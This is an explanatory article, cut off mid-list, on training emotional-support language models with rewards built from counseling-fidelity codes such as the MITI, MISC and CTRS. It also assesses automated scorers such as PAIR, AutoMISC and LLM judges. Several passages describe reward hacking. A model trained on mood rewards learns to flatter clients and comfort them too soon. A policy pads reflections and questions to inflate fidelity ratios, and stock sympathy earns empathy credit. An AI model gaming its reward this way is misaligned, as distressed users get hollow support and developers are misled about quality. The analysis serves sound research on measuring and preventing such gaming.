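# Rewarding Counseling Fidelity: Clinical Process Codes as Training Signals for Emotional-Support Dialogue

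## What are counseling-fidelity codes, and why reward them?

Counseling fidelity is how closely and skillfully a counselor carries out a defined method of treatment. Clinical researchers measure it by labeling what the counselor does in recorded sessions, such as asking a question, repeating what the client just said, or giving unrequested advice. These labels, and the ratings that go with them, are fidelity codes. Clinicians developed them for treatment trials and for training therapists. Some developers of language models now use them for emotional-support dialogue, in which a program tries to help someone in distress. During training, the model earns a higher score when its replies count as good counseling under the clinicians' definitions. An alternative is to score the model by whether the person it talks to seems to feel better.

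Fidelity has two parts, according to *The quality of research exploring in-session measures of CBT competence*, a systematic review of rating tools for cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). Adherence is whether therapists deliver the therapy the manual describes, and competence is how skillfully they deliver it. A counselor can adhere without being competent, and some codes measure one part much better than the other.

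### Six replies to one complaint

The replies in the table respond to a client who complains that her mother insists on staying independent, yet phones four times a day with trivial questions and then gets angry when the client offers advice. The example comes from *Revised Global Scales* (Moyers, Martin and colleagues, 2010), the manual for version 3.1.1 of the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). The first four replies are lightly reworded from that manual, and the last two fit its definitions of advice and confrontation. The right-hand column gives the labels of version 4.2.1, from *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015).

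| Counselor's reply | Type of reply | MITI 3.1.1 | MITI 4.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you struggling to work out what she really wants?" | Closed question | Closed question | Question |
| "What do you think she really wants?" | Open question | Open question | Question |
| "Your mother is stressing you out." | Simple reflection | Simple reflection | Simple reflection |
| "You're struggling to work out what she really wants." | Complex reflection | Complex reflection | Complex reflection |
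| "You should let some of those calls go to voicemail." | Unasked advice | MI non-adherent | Persuade |
| "That's a selfish way to talk about your own mother." | Confrontation | MI non-adherent | Confront |

A closed question invites a narrow answer, such as yes or no, while an open question allows a wide range of answers. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said. A complex reflection adds meaning or feeling that the client implied. This client never said she couldn't work out what her mother wants; the counselor inferred it. Counselors offer the inference as a statement partly so that the client can correct it if it is wrong.

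The closed question and the complex reflection use almost the same words. Moyers and colleagues tell coders to count a reflection as a question if it is spoken with a rising tone. In a text chat, a question mark and a change in word order turn the reflection into a question. The code for advice also depends on how the counselor introduces it. If the counselor first asks whether the client would like a suggestion about the calls, version 4.2.1 codes the advice as Persuade with Permission instead of Persuade, and credits the request itself as Seeking Collaboration.

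### Motivational interviewing and the MITI

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counseling style that helps people resolve ambivalence about changing a behavior, such as drinking, smoking or neglecting their blood sugar. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it around the idea that clients should talk themselves into changing. An MI counselor listens for change talk, meaning statements in favor of changing ("I'd have more money if I quit"), and for sustain talk, meaning statements in favor of staying the same ("a cigarette is the only thing that calms me down"). The counselor explores the change talk, does not linger on the sustain talk, and gives advice only if the client asks for it or agrees to hear it.

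The MITI measures how well a counselor practices MI. It is the most widely used standard in MI research and training, according to *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of MI in veterinary practice. The latest version is 4.2.1. A coder, who knows in advance which behavior the client might change, listens to a random 20-minute segment of a session and does two tasks.

One of the coder's jobs is to count the counselor's behaviors. The coder divides the counselor's speech into utterances, each a complete thought, and gives each utterance at most one of ten behavior codes. Besides the labels in the table, the codes cover giving information, affirming the client's strengths or efforts, seeking collaboration and emphasizing the client's autonomy. Greetings, small talk and remarks about what comes next in the session get no code.

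The counting rules make the tallies hard to pad. Moyers and colleagues count at most one reflection and one question before the client speaks again, however many the counselor offers. A coder who cannot decide between a simple and a complex reflection must choose simple. Praise has to be specific, so "Way to go!" does not count. Once a counselor has repeated an affirmation two or three times, coders usually stop counting it. Moyers and colleagues describe affirmations as easy for the interviewer to produce, and they deliberately set a higher bar for codes that matter more to MI. They had some reason to think about padding, since they list hiring among the uses of the instrument.

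The other job is judging. The coder rates the whole stretch from 1 to 5 on four global scales, starting from 3 and moving up or down:

- Cultivating Change Talk, or how actively the counselor encourages the client's own arguments for change;
- Softening Sustain Talk, or how well the counselor avoids dwelling on arguments against it;
- Partnership, or how far the counselor shares power and treats the client as the one who knows most about the problem;
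- Empathy, or how well the counselor grasps the client's point of view, including what the client means but has not said.

Empathy has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Moyers and colleagues tell coders to distinguish it from warmth, sympathy and support, so a kind counselor who misunderstands the client should score low. The mean of the first two scales gives a Technical score, and the mean of Partnership and Empathy gives a Relational score. Coders are meant to rate each scale from an overall impression. The ratings can therefore capture good practice that behavior counts miss, but they are also harder to reduce to rules than the rest of the MITI.

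### Summary measures and thresholds

Raw counts depend on how much the counselor talks, so researchers mostly report ratios. The thresholds below come from the two manuals, which use different names for their levels.

| Summary measure | Calculation | MITI 3.1.1: beginning proficiency / competency | MITI 4.2.1: fair / good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-to-question ratio | all reflections ÷ all questions | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
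| Percentage of complex reflections | complex ÷ all reflections | 40% / 50% | 40% / 50% |
| Percentage of open questions | open ÷ all questions | 50% / 70% | not computed |
| Percentage of MI-adherent replies | adherent ÷ (adherent + non-adherent) | 90% / 100% | totals only, no threshold |
| Global ratings | means of the 1–5 scales | 3.5 / 4 | Relational 3.5 / 4; Technical 3 / 4 |

Version 4 no longer separates open from closed questions, so researchers can't use it to compute a percentage of open questions. It also replaced the percentage of MI-adherent replies with two totals and set no cut-off for either. Researchers who cite the 2015 manual but require 70% open questions or 90% adherence are using thresholds from the 2010 manual.

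Both manuals attribute their thresholds to expert opinion and state that normative and validity data are lacking. A reflection-to-question ratio of 2, for example, is what experienced MI trainers consider good practice, but it has not been shown to be a level above which clients do better. Whether higher scores go with better client outcomes is a separate empirical question.

Suppose a coder finds 12 simple and 8 complex reflections in a session, and 10 open and 6 closed questions. The reflection-to-question ratio is 20 ÷ 16, or 1.25, which counts as fair. Complex reflections make up 8 of 20, or 40%, the minimum for fair. Open questions make up 10 of 16, or 62.5%, which falls between the older manual's two levels. None of these figures measures how accurate the reflections were. A counselor who made only two reflections and asked one question would have a higher ratio, 2.

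### What the MISC and the CTRS add

The MITI descends from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), an older and more detailed instrument. Miller, Moyers and colleagues (2008), in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)*, date its first version to 1997. The main difference from the MITI is that the MISC also codes what the client says. In Houck, Moyers and colleagues' *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, coders label each client utterance as change talk, sustain talk or neither, and sort the first two by type: commitment, desire, ability, reason, need, steps already taken, or other. They also keep the order of events, so a researcher can see what clients tend to say right after a counselor's reflection or warning.

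Reflections in the MISC also carry a sign. If a client badly wants to quit drinking but doubts she can, the counselor may reflect the wish or the doubt. Both replies can be simple reflections, and the MITI counts them identically, leaving the difference to the global ratings. Houck and colleagues have coders mark a reflection of the wish with a plus and a reflection of the doubt with a minus. Reward designers have to choose whether to use these signs, because a reward based on unsigned counts gives equal credit for dwelling on reasons to keep drinking and reasons to stop.

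The MISC has its own percentage of MI-consistent replies, and it is easy to confuse with the MITI's percentage of MI-adherent ones. Both divide approved replies by approved plus disapproved replies. But the MISC's standard list of approved replies includes every reflection and every open question, while the MITI's list holds only a few special behaviors such as affirming or asking permission. Take the session above and add 9 replies of those special kinds and 3 disapproved ones. The MITI 3.1.1 figure is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, well short of beginning proficiency. The MISC figure is 39 ÷ 42, or about 93%. Someone who compared that 93% with the MITI's 90% threshold would pass a counselor whom the MITI fails. (Houck and colleagues define a shorter list too, without reflections and questions, for studies of sequence, so even "the MISC percentage" can mean two things.)

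The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) assesses skill in CBT, which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going and has more structured sessions than MI. According to the Beck Institute, a CBT training organization, Jeffrey Young and the institute's co-founder Aaron Beck developed the scale in 1980. An observer rates 11 skills from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. Gordon (2006) divides them into six general skills (agenda setting, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, and pacing) and five specific to cognitive therapy (guided discovery, focus on key thoughts or behaviors, strategy for change, application of techniques, and homework).

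Written anchors describe what each score requires. On the agenda item of the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), a therapist who sets no agenda gets 0 and one who sets a vague agenda gets 2. A 4 requires a mutually satisfactory agenda with specific target problems, and a 6 requires priorities that fit the available time and that the therapist then follows. No single reply can earn a 6, because the rater has to see the rest of the session. A revised version, A. Miller's *CTRS-R and CBT Checklist* (2022), breaks the items into yes-or-no criteria, which look easier to automate. One condition for a 3 on pacing is that the session last 45 to 55 minutes, and it is unclear how that would apply to a text chat.

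### From a code to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model, which researchers in this setting call the policy, reads a conversation so far and writes a reply. Some procedure gives the reply a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more probable and replies like the low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats many thousands of times. In symbols, training searches for the weights θ that maximize

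J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

where x is a conversation so far, y is the reply the policy writes with weights θ, R is the reward, and E is the average over conversations and replies. The client's welfare appears nowhere in that expression except through R.

Human coders cannot supply R at this scale. According to figures cited in *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021), a coder trains for about three months to become proficient and may then need two hours to code a 20-minute MI session. A program has to do the scoring instead, so its agreement with trained coders matters a good deal.

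Any measurable R is a proxy for something harder to measure. A mood proxy, such as the amount of positive emotion in the client's last message, stands in for the client's wellbeing. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the measured reward without producing what the reward was meant to measure. This requires no intent from the model, because if flattering replies score well, training makes them more common.

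The woman with the difficult mother shows how a mood proxy could lead there. One reply tells her she is a wonderfully patient daughter and that things will surely settle down. She writes back that she needed to hear that, and the reward is high. The complex reflection from the table might instead lead her to agree and add that the calls frighten her, because her mother used to manage fine on her own. That message is sadder, so the reward is lower, even though she has just said what is bothering her. Optimizing for the mood of the next message favors the compliment. It also favors comforting people before finding out what is wrong, and changing the subject to avoid the problem. Measuring mood at the end of the conversation would help somewhat, but she could leave happier and still be no better able to deal with her mother. If the client is simulated, meaning that a language model plays the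 person seeking support, even the improvement in mood is only generated text.

### The case for rewarding conduct

In counseling, a process reward scores what the counselor does, whatever the client then feels, while an outcome reward scores a result in the client, such as lower distress. One advantage of a process reward is that the counselor's conduct appears in the transcript. A reviewer who doubts a score can check the sentence it was based on, whereas a client's inner state has to be inferred. Clinicians have also developed written standards for conduct over decades, for purposes unrelated to training chatbots. And because a process reward does not require the client to report feeling better, it gives the model no incentive to extract such reports.

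The instruments already score the clinician's conduct somewhat separately from its results. Moyers and colleagues tell coders not to lower a clinician's score when the clinician tried to draw out change talk but the client offered none. On the Beck Institute's form, raters focus on the therapist's skill and allow for how difficult the patient seems. A fair reward for counseling needs a similar separation, since the policy has no control over which clients it is given.

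Some evidence suggests that the codes can at least be applied to a machine. In *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) built a physical-activity coach by prompting GPT-4, a language model, without reward training, and tried it with 16 people. Trained human coders using the MITI rated the coach's behavior as MI-consistent or neutral 93% of the time, and it was more MI-consistent than plain GPT-4. The 93% is not comparable with the thresholds above because it includes neutral codes. The coach also aimed to change a behavior, as MI assumes, which much emotional support does not.

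The argument from visibility is weakened by the MITI's reliance on audio. Moyers and colleagues developed it mostly on recordings, and they use tone of voice to tell many confrontations from reflections. "You were at the bar again" could be either, depending on how it is said. Transcripts lose the tone of voice, and a text-only model's replies have none to begin with.

Written standards don't settle every case of flattery either. In an example of MISC coding from Flemotomos and colleagues, a client says she doesn't feel able to do something, and the counselor's reply, "Sure you can," is coded as a confrontation. The reply is encouraging and might well lift her mood, but it counts against the counselor under the MISC because it contradicts her. In an example from Moyers and colleagues, a client calls herself a terrible mother, and the clinician answers that she is having troubles but is still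 a great one. They code that reply as an affirmation. So how well a fidelity reward protects against premature comfort depends on which scheme the developers choose and how strictly the scorer applies it.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "process reward" usually means scoring each step of a model's reasoning, such as each line of a solution to a mathematics problem, instead of only the final answer. A line of algebra is right or wrong, and the final answer provides an independent check on whether good steps lead to a correct solution. A counselor's reflection is apt or clumsy rather than right or wrong, and whether it helped may only become clear weeks later, outside the conversation. A process reward in counseling also doesn't have to score individual steps. A single CTRS total for a whole session is still a process reward, because it rates what the therapist did.

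A fidelity code is still a proxy. The score is supposed to track skillful counseling, which is supposed to help the client. A policy can learn to score well without counseling skillfully, and this may go unnoticed in how clients fare. For example, a policy could start every message with something a scorer will label a complex reflection and end it with one question. Its reflections would be 100% complex, which is "good" on the MITI, and its reflection-to-question ratio would be 1, which is "fair", even if the reflections were glib or slightly off. A strict human coder would reject some of them and lower the Empathy rating, but an automated scorer might not. Rewarding fidelity does remove the direct reward for cheering the client up. It remains to be established whether this removes the incentive to game the measure or only moves it to the new measure and, if it moves, whether clients are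 worse off with a model that flatters them or one that has only learned to sound like a counselor.

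## How is a conversation turned into a fidelity score?

An automated scorer usually divides each turn of a transcript into utterances, codes each utterance, combines the codes into a measure of the session, and rescales that measure into a reward.

Choices at each step affect the score. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoMISC, a program that uses a language model to label transcripts with the MISC's codes. In one example, a smoker mentions a "same old routine". The counselor replies that smoking seems to be a regular part of it, asks "How do you feel about that routine?" and then asks whether it ever feels different. AutoMISC splits this turn into three utterances: a simple reflection, an open question and a closed question. The reflection-to-question ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5.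 The MITI counts at most one question per turn, so under its rule the ratio is 1 ÷ 1, or 1, which is "fair".

A developer could also rescale the ratio by dividing it by 2, the MITI's level for good practice, and capping the result at 1, so that this turn scores either 0.25 or 0.5. Without the cap, extra reflections would keep raising a policy's reward after it had passed the level that MI trainers recommend. *CAMI* (2025), a study of an MI counselor built from language models, reports that 82.4% of one rival system's reflections were complex and treats this as a possible sign of overuse. It counts paraphrases and summaries as complex, but other researchers class a paraphrase as simple, so developers need to check what a label covers before they train on it.

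### Ranking reflections with PAIR

A scorer can also skip the counting and grade a reply directly. *PAIR* (Prompt-Aware Margin Ranking; Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model to score any reply from 0 to 1 on how well it reflects what the client just said, which is the "prompt" in the name. The model was built to give trainee counselors quick feedback.

Their data start from 318 short client statements about smoking, diabetes, vaccination and similar topics. For each statement, an MI expert wrote two complex reflections, one simple reflection and two non-reflections. Because experts may find it hard to imitate bad counseling, the researchers also collected three more non-reflections per statement by asking crowdworkers to give the client advice. *VERVE* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2023), a later study of rewriting trainees' replies, reports totals of 636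 complex reflections, 318 simple ones and 1,590 non-reflections.

In one example, a client says that her mother died of breast cancer and that she will die of it too. The complex reflection acknowledges how devastating the death was and adds, "You're worried you may die the same way she did." The simple reflection is "You believe you will die from breast cancer, just like your mom." The non-reflection is "Are you giving up?" Non-reflections are the lowest class, which includes questions like this one and unwanted advice. A high score therefore means that the reply is a reflection, which is only one part of good counseling.

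The model takes the client's statement and the reply as input. In early experiments it tended to score replies without using the statement, so a reply in good MI style could score well even if it was unrelated to what the client had said. Used as a training signal, such a scorer would reward a dialogue system for repeating one all-purpose reflection to every client. Min and colleagues therefore paired reflections written for one client with another client's statement and trained the model to treat these mismatched pairs as non-reflections.

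Training minimizes a loss, a number that is zero when the scores are far enough apart. Let s(p, r) be the score of reply r to client statement p. The labels CR, SR and NR stand for a complex reflection, a simple reflection and a non-reflection, m is a reflection taken from another client's conversation, and μ is the required gap, or margin, between neighboring levels. Then

L_gap = max{0, μ − (s(p, r_CR) − s(p, r_SR))} + max{0, μ − (s(p, r_SR) − s(p, r_NR))} + max{0, 2μ − (s(p, r_CR) − s(p, r_NR))}

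L_prompt = max{0, 2μ − (s(p, r_CR) − s(p, m_CR))} + max{0, μ − (s(p, r_SR) − s(p, m_SR))}

and the total loss is L = L_gap + L_prompt.

Suppose that μ is 0.3 and that a half-trained model gives the complex reflection 0.80, the simple one 0.65 and the non-reflection 0.20. It gives the mismatched complex reflection 0.70 and the mismatched simple one 0.25. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Comparison | Required gap | Actual gap | Loss |
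|---|---|---|---|
| Complex over simple | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Simple over non-reflection | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Complex over non-reflection | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Complex over mismatched complex | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Simple over mismatched simple | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.65 |

The model ranks every pair correctly but still incurs a loss. Most of the loss comes from the complex reflection meant for somebody else, so the next adjustment will mainly lower that reflection's score and raise the genuine one's.

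This protection makes the model less accurate on replies that match the client. When every reply in the test set matched, the model without L_prompt ranked a complex reflection first for 93% of client statements, and the full model did so for only 64%. Once Min and colleagues added mismatched replies, the correlation between scores and true levels was 0.51 without L_prompt and 0.74 with it. The simpler model might be preferable for grading students, who rarely answer the wrong client. I expect the full model to be safer as a reward, because a policy in training can drift toward replies that no student would write. Neither version is trained on many replies that are on topic but misread the client, so even the full model may not learn to reject them. Its mismatched replies come from randomly chosen conversations, which teach it to reject clearer errors, such as a reflection about cigarettes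 offered to someone worried about cancer.

Min and colleagues also tried PAIR in a graduate MI course with 30 students, where a student instructor labeled about 3,000 replies. PAIR's scores, divided into three bands, matched the label for 92% of complex reflections but only 68% of non-reflections. Overall agreement was about 91%, but a scorer that labeled every reply a complex reflection would have reached 85%, because most of the students' replies were complex reflections.

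In a journal follow-up to the study, *Evaluating Language Models for Assessing Counselor Reflections* (2026), Min and colleagues compared PAIR with three larger language models prompted to do the same job. PAIR beat them all, but the best of them was GPT-3.5, so the result is weak evidence about current models. PAIR had the most trouble separating simple from complex reflections. Among replies to a client struggling to quit cocaine, it gave a complex reflection 0.82 and a simple one 0.77, while unwanted advice got 0.11. Complex reflections in the training data are also more than twice as long as simple ones on average, which could have taught PAIR to reward length. However, the researchers found only a slight link between length and score.

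### Coding every utterance

PAIR grades one skill, while AutoMISC tries to apply all 19 of the MISC's counselor codes without any training of its own. A language model first picks one of six broad groups, such as questions or MI-inconsistent statements, and then a code within that group. Its prompt includes the preceding turns because the right code can depend on whether the client agreed earlier to hear advice.

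Ali and colleagues compared AutoMISC with human labels on ten transcripts of smokers talking to a chatbot. Using GPT-4.1, the best of the four language models they tried, AutoMISC matched the human code for 68% of the chatbot's 580 utterances and 70% of all utterances, including the clients'. Its macro F1 on the counselor codes was only 0.42. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a scorer finds most instances of a code and is usually right when it assigns that code. Macro F1 averages the F1 of every code, so rare codes count as much as common ones.

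A gap between accuracy and macro F1 usually means that the scorer does well on common codes and badly on rare ones. For example, if 95 of 100 utterances are questions and 5 are confrontations, a scorer that labels everything a question is 95% accurate. Its F1 is 0.97 for questions and 0 for confrontations, so its macro F1 is 0.49. In counseling, the rare codes include the ones that are most important for a reward to detect. The human coders found no confrontations or warnings in the ten chatbot transcripts, so the 68% is not evidence that AutoMISC would detect one.

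Ali and colleagues also labeled ten live sessions that contained more bad practice. On these sessions, AutoMISC's accuracy on counselor codes fell to 46% and its macro F1 to 0.35. It identified only 1 of 15 confrontations, and coded five of the others as simple reflections and four as closed questions. If a reward function gave +1 for each reflection, −1 for each confrontation, and 0 for anything else, the correct total for those 15 confrontations would be −15, but AutoMISC's labels would produce +4.

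Fifteen is a small sample, and the live transcripts were full of interruptions and transcription errors. But the 68% was probably too high, because the researchers had refined their prompts on the same chatbot transcripts they used to measure it.

Errors on common codes can also distort a summary measure. The counts below come from comparing AutoMISC's labels with the human labels in the two sets of transcripts.

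| Transcripts | Complex share of reflections, human coders | Complex share of reflections, AutoMISC |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with a chatbot | 42 of 176 (24%) | 57 of 151 (38%) |
| Live sessions | 85 of 222 (38%) | 24 of 247 (10%) |

AutoMISC overstated the share of complex reflections for the chatbot and understated it for human counselors, so a developer could not correct the error by subtracting a constant. The chatbot figures matter more for training, since a policy's replies will resemble a chatbot's. Human coders had labeled 31 of the 57 utterances that AutoMISC labeled complex reflections as simple ones, so more than half of any bonus for complex reflections would have gone to simple ones.

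### How far human coders agree

All these comparisons treat the human labels as correct, but human coders often disagree. Researchers usually measure their agreement with kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two coders agree on 80% of utterances and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

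Four engineering students with no formal training in MI labeled the AutoMISC transcripts, and experienced MI clinicians helped them settle disagreements. Kappa for the 19 counselor codes was 0.54 on their first five transcripts and 0.70 on the next five, after a two-hour meeting with the clinicians. The improvement shows that coders can learn a shared convention, but other clinicians might choose a different one. On the live sessions, kappa was only 0.47 for the counselor codes and 0.30 for the detailed client codes, both below the target of 0.6 that Ali and colleagues had set. Agreement was higher when the coders only had to pick one of the six broad groups, at 0.79 for the chatbot and 0.63 for the live sessions.

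Noisy labels limit how well anyone can validate a scorer. If one human label in five is wrong, a flawless scorer will appear to be 80% accurate. A scorer that reproduces the coders' mistakes could score at least as high, and no one could tell the two apart from accuracy alone. During training, random label errors mostly slow learning, since they cancel out over many replies. But if coders tend to call long reflections complex, a scorer fitted to their labels will do the same, and the policy will learn to write long reflections.

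### Prompting a judge with a rubric

In newer systems the scorer is often a judge, a general-purpose language model given the transcript and a written rubric. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on real therapy for people with psychosis. It used the Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis, whose 60 items cover general skills, such as keeping to an agenda, and specific ones, such as working on key thoughts or training social skills. Each item becomes a yes-or-no decision about whether the therapist acted appropriately. Two expert supervisors rated 30 hour-long sessions, and on the ten that both rated, their agreement (kappa) was 0.71.

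The best judges reached 0.46 to 0.50, and the way they were prompted made a large difference. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a clinic's own computer, did best when it judged six items at a time and had to extract relevant passages before deciding. Its balanced accuracy was then 72%, where guessing would give 50%. With all 60 items at once, it reached 61%. A larger model, Gemma4-26B, did better with all 60 items together. Gemma did very badly when it had to decide first and justify the decision afterwards. Its balanced accuracy fell between 52% and 58%, and it overestimated how often therapists met the criteria by 24 to 28 percentage points. Such a lenient judge is a poor source of reward because it approves of nearly everything.

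Requiring evidence first also helped in *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of MI counselors under pressure from reluctant clients. Its judge gives each reply two marks from 0 to 3, one for goal persistence (whether the reply keeps change under discussion) and one for relational attunement (whether it reflects the client's position and feelings without arguing). Different judges initially disagreed about goal persistence. Those marks became reliable when the judge had to quote the words that kept change under discussion, and could give a 2 or 3 only if such words existed. Reporting the two marks separately is also useful, because a combined score can hide opposite mistakes. A reply that warmly agrees there is no need to change might get 0 for persistence and 2 for attunement, while a lecture about drinking might get 2 and 0, giving both the same total.

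Pillai and colleagues then ran their best judge on 102 sessions from a separate trial, in which one therapist delivered both CBT and a supportive control treatment. The CBT sessions scored higher on all five specific skills, and the difference was statistically significant for four. In the main study, average scores for social skills training rose from 1.3 out of 6 to 3.2 in weeks 7 and 8, when the treatment manual calls for it. These results are encouraging, but they are mainly evidence about adherence. It is easier to detect whether a therapist set homework than whether the homework was any good. The difference was not significant for guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions through questions and probably depends more on competence than the other four skills.

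### Reward models over a course of treatment

A reward also has to rank replies to the same client, and some faults are apparent only in light of the earlier treatment. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, built from 118 six-session CBT cases. A reward model, meaning any model that scores or compares replies, receives a summary of the treatment so far and the latest exchange. It must pick the counselor's original reply over alternatives that language models wrote to contain a subtle fault. The faults come from 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope. Three licensed CBT practitioners tried 200 pairs of original and faulty replies and picked the original 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

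The best reward model chose correctly in 86% of pairs. When it had to rank the original above four faulty replies at once, it succeeded in 67% of cases, and no model did better than 73%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that pairwise tests may overstate how well reward models work. Part of the drop is expected, since a model with an independent 86% chance against each of four rivals would beat them all only 56% of the time. But the harder test is closer to training, where a policy produces many candidate replies and the reward model is used to pick the best one.

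The models were better at detecting open misbehavior, such as judging or devaluing the client, than harm that builds up gradually. When there were four faulty alternatives, even strong models often scored below 65% on replies meant to leave the client with more problems, less hope or unpleasant feelings. They also did comparatively badly on agreeing the aims of treatment and on agenda setting, although agenda setting is one of the skills the CTRS rates.

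Asking the judges to reason step by step did not help much. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy against four rivals from 63% to 58%, while giving the model relevant CBT reference material raised it to 66%. This is compatible with the benefit that Pillai and colleagues found, because their judges had to extract passages from the transcript instead of reasoning freely.

The benchmark probably underestimates current judges, since most of the models it tested were small or are now old. But its results may be too optimistic in another respect, because a reward model could gain some accuracy by recognizing writing style. Language models wrote all the faulty replies, while many of the originals came from textbooks and recorded cases. Although the cases are long, each question is about a single reply, and a summary may leave out the small slights that add up to harm.

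### Scoring each reply or the whole session

Developers can give a reward after every reply or once at the end of a session, but some fidelity measures only make sense at the end. For example, the reflection-to-question ratio is undefined for a reply that contains no question. To score each reply, a developer could instead give +1 for each reflection and −2 for each question. The sum over a session is positive exactly when the ratio is above 2, which preserves the MITI's threshold for good practice. But the sum also grows with the number of reflections, which the ratio was designed to prevent.

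Both approaches face the problem of credit assignment, or working out which action deserves credit for a result. A reward for each reply identifies exactly which reply the algorithm should make more likely, but doesn't account for what the reply led to. Suppose the counselor asks a well-chosen question, the client describes a fear she has never mentioned, and the counselor reflects it. PAIR would put the question in its lowest class and give the reflection the highest score, even though the counselor would have had nothing to reflect without the question.

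A session score can take this into account, but it is one number for perhaps 20 replies. If a session scores above average despite one confrontation, a simple training algorithm makes all 20 replies more likely, including the confrontation. Over thousands of sessions this should even out, as long as sessions with confrontations score lower on average, but the signal is weak. If the score is the share of MI-consistent replies, one bad reply in 20 lowers it by five percentage points, and the scorer's errors can easily be larger.

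Errors in coding single utterances partly cancel out over a session. Ali and colleagues used only AutoMISC's percentage of MI-consistent replies to predict whether experts had rated a session as high or low quality. They were right for 87% of 258 sessions, even though AutoMISC's individual codes were often wrong. The reflection-to-question ratio gave the right prediction for 70%. But telling good sessions from bad ones is easier than ranking sessions that are all fairly good, and a modern policy may already produce fairly good sessions before it is trained on a fidelity reward. In a master's thesis on the same system, Ali (2025) ran AutoMISC on two versions of a smoking-cessation chatbot that had no such training. Both followed MI standards in 99% of their utterances, so a reward based on that percentage could improve them very little.

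## What happens when single replies are rewarded?

Training on single replies raises the rewarded scores. It is less clear that the replies become better counseling, because the same automated scorer often both provides the reward and measures the reported improvement. Two MI experts who read the output of one such system rated it far lower than one would expect from its automated scores.

### Rewarding gains in empathy

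*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes PARTNER, an early system that edits replies instead of writing them from scratch. It was built for TalkLife, a platform where people describe their troubles and other users answer. In one example, someone writes that they can't deal with part of their bipolar disorder, and a supporter replies, "Don't worry! Try to relax. Anyone you can talk to?" The improved version drops "Don't worry!" and adds that being manic is scary and that the supporter is sorry to hear about it.

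PARTNER adapts GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to edit replies. It processes two sentences at a time and can insert a new sentence, replace an existing one, or stop. A classifier rates the reply's empathy from 0 to 6, with up to two points each for emotional reactions (warmth or compassion), interpretations (showing an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences) and explorations (asking about them). The main reward is the edited reply's score minus the original's. This is a process reward, although the scale is not one of the MI or CBT codes.

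A model trained on that reward alone could raise it in ways that help nobody, so Sharma and colleagues added three more terms.

| Term | What it measures | Bad edit it was meant to prevent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in empathy | Classifier's score after the edit, minus the score before | | 1 |
| Fluency | How probable the wording is under a general language model | Empathic words in a garbled order, such as "Scary it is manic being" | 10 |
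| Coherence | Estimated probability that the new sentence belongs with the old ones | Sympathy for a lost job, followed by congratulations on a promotion | 0.1 |
| Mutual information | How well a model can predict the reply from the post, and the post from the reply | "I understand how you feel", sent to everyone | 0.1 |

The fluency term can't replace the coherence term, because both sentences about the job are fluent. The mutual-information term penalizes stock sympathy mainly through its backward prediction of the post from the reply. Nobody could guess what a person had posted from "I understand how you feel", but a reply that mentions mania narrows the possibilities considerably.

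MIME, an earlier model for empathic chat that Sharma and colleagues used as a comparison, raised the empathy score by 1.21 points on average with stock sympathy, giving nearly the same reply to everyone. Its count of different word pairs was only 2% of its total word count, against 38% for PARTNER. PARTNER raised empathy by 1.64 points, up from 0.75 before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to restore empathic sentences that the researchers had deleted from good replies.

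There is much less evidence that the extra terms worked. Removing the coherence term lowered measured coherence only from 0.303 to 0.301. Without the mutual-information term, replies were very slightly less specific and slightly more diverse. The coherence term's low weight may explain its small effect. Coherence runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.1, so an edit that gained one point of empathy but made no sense in context would lose at most 0.1 for being incoherent. Sharma and colleagues did not report a version without the fluency term.

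In the human evaluation, six graduate students in clinical psychology preferred PARTNER's edits to those of the other models for empathy and specificity, which suggests that the gain was more than an artifact of the classifier. But about 80–90% of the time, they preferred rewrites by people with training similar to their own over PARTNER's.

Scorers meant to measure good conduct can also reward different things. In a preliminary experiment for PAIR, the reflection scorer, Min and colleagues compared its scores with those of a classifier from Sharma's group. Emotional reactions tended to score low as reflections. So "I'm sorry to hear this is troubling you" could earn credit from PARTNER's reward and very little from PAIR's. The same is probably true of an exploring question, since PAIR puts questions in its lowest class. Policies trained on the two scorers would learn different, recognizable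 styles of support.

### Training a model to write reflections

Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, used PAIR as a reward. The policy was T5-base, a small language model that reads one client statement and writes one reflection. They first trained it in the ordinary supervised way, on example replies from the PAIR data and from online support forums. Then they trained it further on three rewards:

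- reflection, which is PAIR's score for the reply;
- fluency, calculated much as in PARTNER;
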